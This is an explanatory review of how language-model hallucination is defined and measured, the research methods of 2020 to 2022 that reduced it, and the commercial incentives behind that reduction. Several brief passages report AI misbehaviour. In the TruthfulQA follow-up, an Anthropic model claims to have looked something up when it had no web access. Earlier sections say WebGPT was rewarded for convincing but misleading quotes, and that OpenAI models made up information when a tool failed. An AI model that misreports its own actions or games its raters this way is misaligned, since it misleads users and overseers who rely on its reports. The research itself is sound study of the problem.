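# How Language Models Came to Hallucinate Less, and How Much of the Credit Belongs to Commercial Pressure

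## What hallucination is, how it is counted and why its decline is debated

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The best-known product that uses one is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. These models write fluently about almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it is plausible and confidently stated but false or unsupported.

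In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT produced a title and placed the work at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's model gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave another and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles and all three years were wrong.

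Errors like these limit what a company can sell. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, called hallucination one of the major barriers to wider adoption. Developers have since reported large falls in hallucination. The press release for an international review of AI safety, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), also described hallucinations as less common than before. The review itself was more cautious, saying that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

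Companies had a financial incentive to reduce hallucination, and by many measures it has declined. That makes it a useful test of the broader claim that markets will deliver reliable AI without help from people who fund safety research. There is dispute over how far hallucination has declined, which depends on what one counts, and over who deserves the credit, which depends on what would have happened otherwise.

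### How developers build a model, and where false statements get in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes model development as a series of stages, which overlap in practice. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text from across the internet. Some of that text is wrong, and a model can reproduce the errors. The text also stops at some date, so anything a model produces about later events is either outdated or a guess.

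In the next stage, pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, whenever it predicts wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a "base model". Nobody labels the sentences true or false. The model learns patterns, which is enough for spelling but not for facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the Kalai paper, compares this to learning from labeled pet photos. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog". If the labels give each pet's birthday instead, no algorithm, however advanced, will learn to predict the birthdays.

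Kalai and colleagues turn the analogy into a theorem. It implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the text is true. Other errors come from the way a model represents its input. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text in chunks (here something like D/EEP/SEE/K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek's R1 counts letters reliably. It is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and it spells the word out in that chain.

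Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to steer it towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Post-training removes some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it can also add some. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that teaching a model new facts at this stage can encourage it to hallucinate. Giving points for right answers and nothing for "I don't know" also trains a model to guess. Post-training can also worsen calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

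Finally a company builds a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The most important addition for hallucination is retrieval: the product fetches documents or web pages and gives them to the model before it answers. Retrieval can supply a fact that pretraining missed. It also brings new ways to fail, since the page may be wrong, the model may garble it, or the search tool may break. OpenAI's earlier models made up information when a tool was unreliable, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model it releases.)

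According to the same card, ChatGPT browses the web by default, while many queries sent to OpenAI's models through other companies' software do not use browsing. A single model therefore has at least two hallucination rates on any test, one with browsing and one without, which matters for every figure that follows.

### True, or supported by the source

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model to answer from a document that says Google was founded in 2001, when the real year is 1998. If the model answers 1998, the answer is factually accurate but not grounded, because the document does not support it. If it answers 2001, the answer is grounded but false. Which answer counts as the failure depends on the user. A lawyer who wants a contract summarized, for example, needs to know what the contract says, including its mistakes.

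A model's output can also be ungrounded without contradicting its source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine would contradict the article. If the summary instead added that China was testing a COVID-19 vaccine, that might be true, but nothing in the article would support it.

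Retrieval can make a model's answers more accurate, but it also creates new chances for the model to make claims that the retrieved text doesn't support, so a single score for accuracy and grounding would hide the trade-off. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports separate scores for grounding in a given document, for facts the model holds internally and for answers it builds with a search tool.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues count an output as one only when it conflicts with the training data or the user's input. A model whose training text ends in September 2023, for example, might answer a question about the latest Summer Olympics by naming Tokyo, although Paris hosted the Games in 2024. This answer is not a hallucination under their definition, because the training data support it, but it is under the broader and more common definition,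 because it is confident and false.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The rest allowed confident falsehoods to be grouped with answers in which the model signals doubt. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish the two, but only 4 had done so in their own work. The survey was small, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

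Kim and colleagues also split the confident errors by whether any rewording of the question brings out the right answer. If one does, the information is in the model, and a simple change of prompt may be enough. If none does, the model probably needs outside documents or more training. They found existing remedies far more effective on errors that rewording can fix, so a method's apparent success depends partly on the mix of errors in the test.

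### What the rate is a share of

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. A model can get each question right, get it wrong, or abstain by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". The OpenAI card for GPT-5 reports how often two small reasoning models were right and wrong without web access. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% of questions and wrong on 26%. Its predecessor, o4-mini, was right on 24% and wrong on 75%.

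The remaining responses are abstentions. That is 100 − 22 − 26 = 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 100 − 24 − 75 = 1% for o4-mini.

- Accuracy on attempted questions divides right answers by right plus wrong. That gives 22/48, or 46%, against 24/99, or 24%.
- Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly leaves the right answers out of the denominator. That gives 26/78, or 33%, against 75/76, or 99%.
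- A net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. Per hundred questions that gives 22 − 26 = −4 against 24 − 75 = −51.

| Measure on SimpleQA, no web access | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, share of all questions | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 26% | 75% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
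| Abstained, share of all questions | 52% | 1% | – |
| Right, share of attempted questions | 46% | 24% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −4 | −51 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |

o4-mini leads by two points on plain accuracy, the measure that most leaderboards use, but it does much worse on the measures that take account of errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *p* points, o4-mini stays ahead only when 24 − 75*p* is greater than 22 − 26*p*, or when *p* is below 2/49 (about 0.04). To prefer o4-mini, a user would have to mind a false answer less than about one twenty-fifth as much as they value a true one.

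On this test, at least, the newer model hallucinated less because it abstained more, and it showed no gain in what it could recall. For every hundred questions, it attempted 51 fewer than the older model, giving 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. Credit for the fall should therefore go to work on abstention rather than to work on retrieval or on bigger models.

A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would get a net score of 0 and beat both models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), whose test *AA-Omniscience* uses this score, acknowledge that such a program would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tried. It would also have had a hallucination rate of zero, which is a reason to read any hallucination rate alongside the accuracy figure.

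The phrase "hallucination rate" can refer to several of these quantities. In OpenAI's SimpleQA table, it means wrong answers as a share of all questions. Jackson and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, including those answered partly right. Their figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, was 26%, the same as OpenAI's figure for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly, so its 26% is a share of the other 84%, or about 22% of all questions. The rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini is 33% under Jackson and colleagues' definition.

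Even after that conversion the two models are not comparable, because the tests differ in nearly everything else. AA-Omniscience has expert-level questions in fields such as law and medicine, and its instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than being wrong. SimpleQA includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A test can also change under the same name. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, and the company had to explain that the models had not got worse.

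For longer answers, one can count the share of individual claims that are wrong or the share of responses that contain an error. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, the reasoning model o3 made errors in 12.7% of its claims, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error. On SimpleQA without the web, the same model answered 46% of all questions wrong and 54% right. It therefore hardly ever abstained, and its rate in the AA-Omniscience sense would be close to 100%. Its hallucination rate could thus be put anywhere from 13% to nearly 100%, depending on the test and the denominator. The claim-level figures are also uncertain because human reviewers and the automated grader agreed on only 75% of claims in OpenAI's check.

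Comparisons between models are most reliable when one team runs both on the same questions, with the same tools, instructions and grader. If one company published a hallucination figure in 2023 and another published a lower one in 2026, the difference may be almost no evidence of improvement.

### Would it have happened anyway?

If hallucination did fall a great deal, a funder who cares about AI safety will want to know the counterfactual contribution of the work it might have paid for, meaning the difference the work made compared with what would have happened without it. If companies would have reduced hallucination anyway, outside money spent on it changed little, however good the research was. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may waste resources by duplicating it, and may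 also save a profitable company an expense.

Delaney and colleagues look at three commercial motives for safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Usefulness is a strong motive for reducing hallucination, since fewer false outputs could open new markets. Regulation was a weaker one. China's draft rules of 2023 required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but lawmakers removed the requirement from the final text, probably because no system could meet it. Even a company that badly wants fewer errors may still depend on others for ways to reduce them or tests to detect them.

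Four kinds of work compete for the credit:

- Safety-funded work is research paid for by funders whose stated aim is to reduce large-scale risks from AI.
- In-house safety research has the same aim, but employees of an AI company do it and the company pays.
- Other academic work comes from universities and institutes with ordinary science funding and no particular interest in catastrophe.
- Product engineering is what a company does to make its product work and sell.

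A single project can fall into more than one of these categories. Three OpenAI employees wrote the Kalai paper with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, who had support from the US National Science Foundation and a Simons award.

One kind of evidence on this question is who originated a method, which papers and their funding notes usually show. But origin alone is not enough to settle the question. Delaney and colleagues observe that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also makes models more helpful to users. Someone concerned with safety may have invented it, and companies may have spread it for profit. In that case, how much credit commercial pressure deserves depends on how long companies would have taken to invent the method themselves.

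That makes dates important. If an outside group publishes a method that halves errors, and a company would have found it a year later, the group's contribution is only one year of halved errors. If no company was looking, the contribution is much larger. Signs that companies would soon have found the method themselves include several of them arriving at the idea independently, or product teams already working on it when the paper came out. A method that sat unused for years until outsiders built a test that embarrassed the companies would suggest that outsiders contributed more.

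Adoption is harder to trace, because companies disclose little about how they train their leading models. Counting publications is a poor substitute. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, of which 31 were about better human feedback and 3 were about honesty. They note that companies have reasons to keep commercially valuable results private, so the count may miss the work that mattered most.

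Evidence of how much each method reduces hallucination is the scarcest of all. The clean way to measure this is to test one model with and without the method. But a new release usually changes the data, training and tools together, and the developer reports only their combined effect. OpenAI published GPT-5's error rates with and without browsing, which helps to isolate the effect of retrieval, but its section on hallucinations doesn't separate the effects of training data, post-training and longer reasoning.

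## 2020 to late 2022: research on truthful models before mass-market chatbots

Most of the methods that chatbots now use against hallucination had already appeared in research systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The papers on these methods often compare the same model with and without the method. The models are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest.

### Giving a model documents to read

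In 2020 a typical language model held its facts in its weights. Nobody could update a fact without more training, or trace an answer to a source. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, tackled both problems by attaching a searchable copy of Wikipedia to a language model. The team came from Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University. Their system works in three steps:

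1. Before any question arrives, the system builds a document index. It cuts Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. When a question arrives, a second network, the retriever, turns it into a vector too. The system picks the passages whose vectors match the question's best, typically five or ten of them.
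3. A language model called BART reads the question together with each passage and gives every possible answer a probability. The system then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to passages that match the question better.

In symbols, the last step is

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. If BART gives the answer "Lima" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second, the combined probability is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. A variant of the system repeats the averaging for each piece of a word, so that one answer can draw on several passages.

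The retriever had already learned from questions paired with useful passages. The main training run used only questions and right answers, and it adjusted the retriever to favor passages that made the right answer more likely.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system's answer matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieval scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion weights and BART had only 400 million. The team also asked raters to compare 452 pairs of clues in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, one by BART alone and one by BART with retrieval. The raters judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and plain BART more factual in 7.1%. Both clues were poor in another 17.7%, so retrieval still left many errors. For the answer "Washington", plain BART wrote that this state has the most counties in the US, which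 is false. With retrieval, it wrote that this is the only state named after a president.

To test whether the system's answers came from the documents, Lewis and colleagues asked it who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% or less. Replacing the copy of Wikipedia therefore updated the system without retraining.

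However, the system did not rely only on the retrieved documents. It correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, by combining clues in the passages or drawing on its weights. This helped factual accuracy, but it meant that readers could not assume every answer came from the retrieved text.

*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) credits the paper with naming the method. REALM, another such system from that year, added retrieval to pretraining.

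### TruthfulQA and falsehoods learned from people

Retrieval helps when a model lacks a fact. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) studied falsehoods that a model learns from its training text. Lin and Evans were at the University of Oxford and Hilton was at OpenAI. They distinguished these falsehoods from errors caused by a failure to learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812 (the correct answer is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication. It also answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because people often write that and it had learned to repeat it. Lin and colleagues called this second kind of error an imitative falsehood.

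They expected larger models to make fewer errors of the multiplication kind and more of the mirror kind. To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. For 437 of the questions, they tested candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarded any that it consistently answered correctly. They then wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model.

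An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human figures, 94% and 87%, came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, which the models didn't have.

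The finding that larger models were generally less truthful attracted the most attention. The full results for GPT-3 with its default prompt make it look less alarming. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| GPT-3 size (number of weights) | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
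| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |

The share of true answers fell by 17 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. The share of true but uninformative answers, such as the smallest model's reply to the mirror question ("You smash a mirror"), fell by 21 points, which accounts for the whole decline. In all four model families the team tested, the largest model gave more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did.

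Larger models also did worse than smaller ones in a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot avoid answering, so their lower scores did not come only from saying more. No model did significantly better than guessing. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which suggests that the wording of the questions did not cause the result either. The selection of questions seems to have exaggerated the effect for the largest GPT-3. On the 380 questions that the team had not tried on it, its average truth score was 0.28, slightly above the next smaller model's 0.26.

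TruthfulQA is often criticized, fairly, for testing misconceptions more than ignorance. Its questions are built from popular beliefs, so it hardly detects errors such as an invented title for an obscure dissertation. A developer could also raise a model's score by teaching it to debunk myths, without making it any better at recognizing gaps in its knowledge. Lin and colleagues themselves warned that a high score would not show that a model is truthful in specialized fields. TruthfulQA is therefore a poor measure of hallucination as a whole, but it did show that training larger models on the same kind of text would not remove every kind of false statement.

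*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and seven co-authors, most of them at Oxford, proposed that society hold AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. Evans and his co-authors preferred this to a ban on lying because lying depends on what the speaker believes, which is hard to establish for a machine. The paper also distinguished truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes).

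*Truthful AI* argued for a demanding standard on the grounds that AI systems differ from people in ways that make more precise rules feasible, and that the rules could tighten as the technology improved. Evans and co-authors proposed institutions to evaluate systems before release and judge their statements afterwards, along with training aimed explicitly at truthfulness. They also saw a serious danger that whoever controlled the evaluation could use it for censorship or propaganda. The proposal depends on someone being able to judge truth fairly and precisely at scale. The OpenAI team behind WebGPT, a system described below, ran into this difficulty within months, when they found a large gap between the paper's general principles and the specific rules their labelers needed, for example on which websites to trust.

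### InstructGPT and training on human feedback

Lin and colleagues had suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would make them more truthful than increasing their size would. OpenAI did this by training on human feedback, a method researchers had first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the result InstructGPT.

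OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers and trained GPT-3 in three stages. In the first, labelers wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers.

In the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A separate model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score *r* that would reproduce their choices. The training assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B is

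1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as likely as possible.

In the third stage, the language model answered about 31,000 more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its first-stage version, because without one a model can drift into odd text that the reward model overrates.

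This procedure does not check facts directly. The reward model learns what labelers prefer, so it rewards truth only as far as they notice and value it. OpenAI told the labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

InstructGPT nevertheless made up information less often than GPT-3, in 21% of cases against 41%, on requests where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries. This measures groundedness. Summaries and questions about a supplied text were only about 7% of the requests in OpenAI's data. The paper is less clear about TruthfulQA. Its introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, while its results section calls the improvements small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on this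 benchmark than GPT-3 of the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues also published some of InstructGPT's mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model gave several theories about the benefits. The team attributed this to a shortage of training requests with false premises. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The team suspected that this was because it had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters. The reward model had apparently learned to score hedging highly in general.

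Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into pretraining GPT-3. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Search, quotes and links

Three systems combined retrieval with training on human judgments. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model of the same name, a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of what it had done so far, and replied with a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The browser saved each quoted passage with its page title and web address. When the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it wrote an answer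 from the question and the saved quotes.

WebGPT first learned from about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. In the best version, WebGPT browsed and drafted an answer 64 separate times for each question, and the reward model picked one. People preferred the selected answers to a single draft 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

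WebGPT quoted its sources largely to help the labelers. They could check whether a quote supported a claim much faster than they could research whether the claim was true, which can take hours. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, people preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

These preference rates don't show how often the answers were false. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because labelers found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations. The errors that remained were mostly slips in paraphrasing or combining sources. The team also noticed that the training rewarded quotes that labelers would find convincing, even if the quotes misrepresented the evidence as a whole, and worried that citations would make wrong answers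 look more authoritative.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a different approach, in which Google's LaMDA chatbot drafted a reply from memory and then checked it. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, which is implausible because Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA then sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" to a search tool twice and found nothing to support the claim. The final reply instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to the source.

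The model learned this from crowdworkers, who looked up the claims in its replies and rewrote them using what they found. The tools also included a calculator and a translator. After this training, known sources supported 73.2% of the model's replies that made claims about the outside world. Crowdworkers with the search tool did far better. Thoppilan and colleagues added that their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

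DeepMind's system, GopherCite, had to support each answer with an exact quote. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search, read the top results, and wrote an answer followed by a quote from one of the pages. The software restricted the quote to text that appeared word for word in the source, so GopherCite could not invent one. The model drafted up to 64 answers and a reward model chose the best.

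Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of a set of short factual questions and on 67% of a set that called for explanations. The samples were small (115 and 121 questions), so the margin of error is six or seven points.

GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" if its best draft scored below a threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, about 90% of its short answers and 80% of its explanations passed.

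Abstention also withheld good answers. Per hundred short questions, the system gave about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones without abstention, and 63 good and 7 bad with it, so abstaining avoided 13 bad answers but withheld 17 good ones. The tradeoff was better for explanations, where abstaining avoided about 19 bad answers and withheld 11 good ones per hundred questions. The operator could adjust this balance by changing the threshold.

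### How the new systems did on TruthfulQA

Evans, Lin and Hilton returned to their test in a February 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They compared newer models from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's InstructGPT and WebGPT did much better than GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher improved on GPT-3 much less, although it was larger and its training text included more scientific papers. OpenAI had trained its two systems to be truthful, while DeepMind had not trained Gopher that way. This fits the original prediction that the kind of training would matter more than size.

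The table shows the share of questions each system answered truthfully, as judged by people. Each team ran its own evaluation, so small differences mean little.

| System | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% |
| Gopher, default prompt | 31% | 21% |
| GopherCite | 22% | 22% |
| WebGPT | 75% | 54% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

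The prompt that encouraged truthfulness nearly tripled the share of GPT-3's answers that were true, but it hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. WebGPT is the only system in the table that clearly raised both shares.

GopherCite could search the web too, but it did no better than Gopher. Raters found 59% of its answers to these questions plausible and supported, yet only 22% were true. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues pointed out that the format encouraged such answers. GopherCite always had to quote something, and no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so it could not support the true answer.

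WebGPT probably did better because OpenAI had told its labelers to value trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. But WebGPT also relied on bad pages at times. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will come true, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

The newer models were also harder to grade. Evans and colleagues found that InstructGPT often said a question was difficult to settle when it was not. Anthropic's model often offered to look something up and then presented what it had "found", though it had no web access. Evans and colleagues did not penalize this unless the answer also contained a concrete false claim. Their automated grader, which had agreed with people on around 90% of answers from earlier models, overrated InstructGPT, seemingly because it had learned to associate caveats with truth. OpenAI had used that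 grader for its first published InstructGPT scores, which were higher than those Evans and colleagues got from human judges.

### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Abstention helps only if something can predict which answers will be wrong. GopherCite used a separate reward model for this. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a language model can make this prediction about its own answers. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights.

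The researchers first tested calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, on multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the options were lettered and the models could see them all before choosing, and calibration improved with size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

For open questions, the team used two methods. In the first, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. These estimates separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, especially in larger models, even though models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. The estimates improved when the model first saw several other answers it had given to the same question, probably because a model's answers are more consistent when it has learned the fact than when it is guessing.

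The second method predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly before it tried. The team had the model answer each question many times and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained an added output to predict that share from the question alone. This worked well on the types of question used in training. After training only on trivia, the output could still partly predict which arithmetic and programming problems the model would solve, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. The estimates also rose when the team supplied a document that contained the answer, although training had included no documents.

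These results could also arise if the added output had only learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably explains much of the result, but not all of it.

Researchers extracted these estimates, and a user would never have seen them. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), by the three researchers who wrote TruthfulQA, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as part of the answer, for example as "90% confidence". After training on arithmetic problems, GPT-3 was well calibrated on similar problems and moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic. This was a narrow test, because arithmetic has clear right answers and doesn't involve the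 obscure names and dates on which models tend to hallucinate.

### What was ready by November 2022

By the time ChatGPT appeared, researchers had published prototypes of most of the methods that chatbot companies later used to reduce false statements. A model could write its own search queries, read the results and answer with links or exact quotes. It could check a draft against a search tool and use a calculator for sums. Developers could train it on human preferences, have a reward model choose among several drafts, and replace weak answers with "I don't know". Of these methods, only preference training had reached the public in a general-purpose model, InstructGPT, which OpenAI offered to outside developers. Google described LaMDA as a recipe for future products, and the companies released their search-based chatbots later.

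Computing power was one obstacle. According to Evans and colleagues, the largest WebGPT system used about 3,700 times as much per answer as the smallest. Model size accounted for a factor of about 230, and the rest came from writing 64 drafts per answer instead of 4. That much computing would hardly have been practical for a free service with millions of users.

Other problems had no working solution, even in prototype. None of the three search systems could reliably tell a trustworthy page from a bad one. Self-knowledge worked best on the kinds of questions a model had been trained on, but users ask a public chatbot all kinds of questions. Developers also had no dependable way to count subtle errors in long answers, so a company could use all of these techniques and still not know how often its product was wrong.

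## Late 2022 to 2024: public errors become costly and companies add web search

Two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta released a public demo of a language model called Galactica. Meta presented it as a model that could reason about scientific knowledge, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. It also produced plausible nonsense in the style of an academic paper. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the team paused the demo three days after announcing it, though researchers could still request the models.

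ChatGPT also made false statements. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*, OpenAI acknowledged in its launch announcement that the problem was "challenging" to fix, yet ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. So false statements alone did not make a product fail in late 2022. Galactica probably fared worse because Meta had aimed it at scientists, who have little use for false papers, while people used ChatGPT for jokes, drafts and code as well as facts.

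When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. VentureBeat reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, explained that people had thrown "vitriol at our face" over Galactica. Someone leaked Llama's weights a week later anyway. Galactica had done some damage to Meta's reputation, and Meta responded by limiting access to Llama, which did not make the model more accurate.

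### Who paid for the errors

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake two days later. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value.

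*A robot’s $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) and *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) tied the loss to the chatbot's mistake. Reuters reporters Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also blamed a disappointing company event on the same day and investors' fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft had shown its own search chatbot the day before. That demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's financial report, but no comparable fall followed when a blogger found them. The $100 billion loss is therefore better explained by investors' doubts about Google's competitive position than by the chatbot's error alone. Still, the loss gave Google's managers a strong reason to avoid another public mistake. In September 2023 Google added a button to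 Bard that compared its answers with search results.

In other cases the developer paid nothing, and courts and bar associations put the burden of checking on the user. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000; OpenAI was not a party. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study of AI tools for lawyers, that by May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Bar associations in California, New York and Florida had also issued guidance on lawyers' duties when they use it.

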